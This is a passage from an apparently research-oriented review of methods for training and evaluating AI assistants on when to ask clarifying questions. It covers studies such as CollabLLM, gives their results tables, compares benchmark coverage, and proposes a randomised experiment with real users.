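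Without extra training, models didn't reliably ask less often when told the penalty for asking. As the penalty rose from 0 to 20, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from asking in 24% of conversations to 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 34% to 22%. Gemma, after training on its own best-scoring conversations, fell from 55% to 18%. But these conversations also end at the first answer, and the researchers chose the penalties rather than measuring anyone's effort.

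### Training on the turns that follow

Developers commonly train assistants on people's preferences between two next messages. A rater who sees only those messages will tend to prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even if the answer is based on a guess. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) instead judges a clarifying question by the answer it leads to.

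One method simulates a user for each answer that annotators accepted for a request. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replies to each question, and the model then answers. A question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and the direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies without a question. Ties go to the direct answer.

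Suppose one simulated user wants the calendar quarter and another the fiscal quarter. If the model charts January to March without asking, it satisfies only the first user and scores 1/2. Asking "Calendar or fiscal?" scores 1 if the model then draws each user the right chart, so training favours asking. If the model ignores the reply and charts January to March for both, asking also scores 1/2, and the tie is broken in favour of answering directly. Training therefore discourages questions when the model can't use the replies.

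The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA. The score measures how well its answers match the accepted ones.

| | Assistant turns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, also trained on ratings of single messages | 2 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, also trained on the later answers | 2 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on examples | 1.40 | 28.2 |
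| Chooses whether to ask, also trained on the later answers | 1.57 | 29.1 |

Looking ahead clearly taught the model to ask better questions but was less successful at teaching it when to ask. Llama 2 scored 24.3 when it chose which requests to ask about, and 23.4 when it asked equally often about randomly selected requests.

The measured gain from asking is probably too large. Even on requests with a single accepted answer, Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 without questions to 42.9 with the best ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that questions help a model recover correct answers in general. But the simulated user knows the answer and can hint at it, whereas a person who asks when a film came out doesn't know the date. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but that wouldn't catch every hint. A direct answer also ends the exchange in this setup, so the training can't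 credit a guess that the user would have corrected.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, let the simulated conversation continue after an answer. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns. The reply's score is the average value of the conversations that could follow, where the value of one conversation is

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

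The task score might measure whether the final code works. The token count covers what the user reads and writes, and λ is the penalty per token. A judge model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes it at once, but adds steps that convert everything to lower case and remove common words. The user objects, but the final version still fails. CollabLLM asks about such choices first, and its code passes. A judge given only the first replies rated the ordinary model's higher, but CollabLLM's question scored much higher when the score took in the next two turns. If the ordinary model had fixed its code after the objection, the same method could have scored its first reply higher.

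Llama 3.1 8B, trained this way, solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems instead of 11%, and used 30% fewer tokens. It also learned to ask for clarification more often, even when a question was clear. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

In the user study, 201 online workers wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama. It was also 15.6% faster than a Llama prompted to ask questions. One participant said the prompted Llama "asked me the same questions over and over". Some participants complained that CollabLLM also asked for information they had already given.

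These results show that training on later turns can produce an assistant people prefer, but they don't isolate the effect of asking, because the assistants also differed in other ways. Every participant had to take at least eight turns, so the times don't show when people would have chosen to stop. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to unnoticed errors. In *Is That Clear?*, people who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, yet accepted more faulty responses unchanged.

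### Newer training methods

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from a detailed description of a photograph, removes up to 15 details, and rewards the assistant for the share it recovers by asking questions. With a patient simulated user, training raised that share from 28% to 78%. Without questions, both the trained and untrained assistants recovered about 14%, so the gain came from asking questions.

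They then had 76 people try to recreate pictures with both assistants, over 456 rounds. In each round, the assistant kept asking questions until the participant chose to stop.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The images were also closer to the originals with the trained assistant. Its dialogue contained 37% more words, but the round took 18% less time, so using RegretBench's word count to estimate time would have ranked the two assistants in the wrong order. Part of the time saved may come from shorter waits, since the trained model wrote less than half as much in total, including its hidden reasoning. The assistant produced each image only once, at the end, so this study has no corrections either.

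The training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* scores each question separately. It compares how likely a fixed copy of the model finds the right answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(right answer | with reply) − log P(right answer | without reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. If a reply to "Could you provide more context?" adds no information, the gain is zero. A second reward depends on whether the assistant asked for clarification on items labelled ambiguous, so it is subject to the weaknesses of those labels. The trained model asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous questions on company accounts, but also on about 26% of clear ones.

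Training with difficult simulated users has so far brought little benefit. Pranav M R and colleagues trained one assistant with users who could stop replying at any point and another with patient users. When tested with users who could stop replying, the first assistant recovered 66% of the details and the second recovered 69%. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) likewise reports that none of its schedules for training with less forthcoming users served those users better than training with forthcoming ones.

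*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the average of a simulated user's ratings across all turns as the reward. A score like this can give credit for a good recovery after a bad first answer. The amount of credit depends on whether the simulated user notices the mistake, which real people often fail to do.

### What each test records

The table lists what existing tests and studies record about a conversation.

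| | First response | Cost of questions | Cost of corrections | Unnoticed errors | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn ambiguity tests | yes | no | no | no | no |
| ClarifyMT-Bench, by Luo and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | no |
| AskBench, by Zhao and colleagues | yes | redundant questions only | no | no | no |
| RegretBench, by Ta and colleagues | yes | assistant's words | no | no | no |
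| Sharded conversations | yes | no | no | no | only after new details |
| LOCI, by Morosini and colleagues | no | turns after a wrong guess | turns | no | yes |
| CollabLLM's user study | no | within total time | within total time | no | no |
| *Is That Clear?* | assigned | effect on later reading time | no | yes | no |

Other benchmarks add useful details but don't fill the gaps. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), for example, plants problems in scientific computing tasks and counts how many the assistant raises before committing to a plan. It also checks whether the plan contradicts anything established earlier in the conversation.

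The two right-hand columns are the hardest to fill together. LOCI measures recovery after a user has rejected an answer, so it skips the stage where a real user might miss the mistake. *Is That Clear?* measures missed mistakes but doesn't test whether the assistant can fix the ones users report.

### Assigning the question or the guess at random

One experiment with real people could record all five quantities. Each participant would get a brief that makes one reading correct, such as "Your manager needs February to April", and would start with the same message, "Chart last quarter's sales." The software would randomly choose whether the assistant asks "Calendar or fiscal?" or draws a chart and states its assumption. The same model would then continue the conversation freely, and the participant would submit a chart when satisfied with it.

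The software could record nearly every quantity in the earlier formula for the cost of a guess.

| Quantity | Measurement |
|---|---|
| p, chance that the guess is right | share of first charts that match the brief |
| q, cost of a question | time from the question to the next chart, less the usual drawing time |
| r, cost of a correction | time from a wrong chart to the next one, less the usual drawing time |
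| d, chance of noticing an error | share of wrong first charts that the participant corrects |
| s, chance of recovery | share of corrections that lead to a right chart |
| F, cost of failed recovery | further time after a failed correction |

It can't record H, the harm from an unnoticed error, because nothing depends on the chart in an experiment. But it can show how large H must be before asking is better. If T is the average time per conversation and W is the share of participants who submit a wrong chart, the two policies break even at

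H = (T for asking − T for guessing) / (W for guessing − W for asking)

Suppose conversations that start with a question take 105 seconds and end in a wrong chart 2% of the time, while those that start with a guess take 90 seconds and end in a wrong chart 6% of the time. The break-even H is 15/0.04, or 375 seconds, so the assistant should guess if an unnoticed wrong chart would waste less than about six minutes and ask if it would waste more. The comparison includes all participants in both groups, so it also counts cases where the question fails or makes people check less carefully.

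The items should include clear requests and requests with one dominant reading. Researchers could estimate how common each reading is by asking people in the relevant job what they would mean by the request. The researchers could still give half the participants the rare reading, so that enough of them see a wrong guess, and then weight the results to match the real proportions.

Wrong answers after a question may be too rare to study, so the researchers should plant some, as *Is That Clear?* did. Its instructions didn't mention errors, which kept people from looking for them. In its pilot, 6 of 21 people noticed a response that broke one of their stated requirements, but only 1 noticed a factual error, so researchers who planted only answers for the wrong quarter would learn little about how often people miss a wrong sales figure.

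An experiment would need about 370 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 6% at the usual 5% significance level. Weighting the readings and using the same people several times would raise that number somewhat. *Is That Clear?* collected 540 responses from 180 people and paid each person about £3, so an experiment of this kind is affordable.

Each participant should request several related charts in one session, because answering a question or correcting a guess once may save work on later charts.

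A written brief also gives every participant a fixed goal, so the experiment can't measure how much a wrong draft helps someone who is still deciding what they want. To measure that, the researchers would have to ask participants to bring their own tasks. The researchers could still assign the first response at random, and ask each participant a week later whether they had used the chart and found anything wrong with it.
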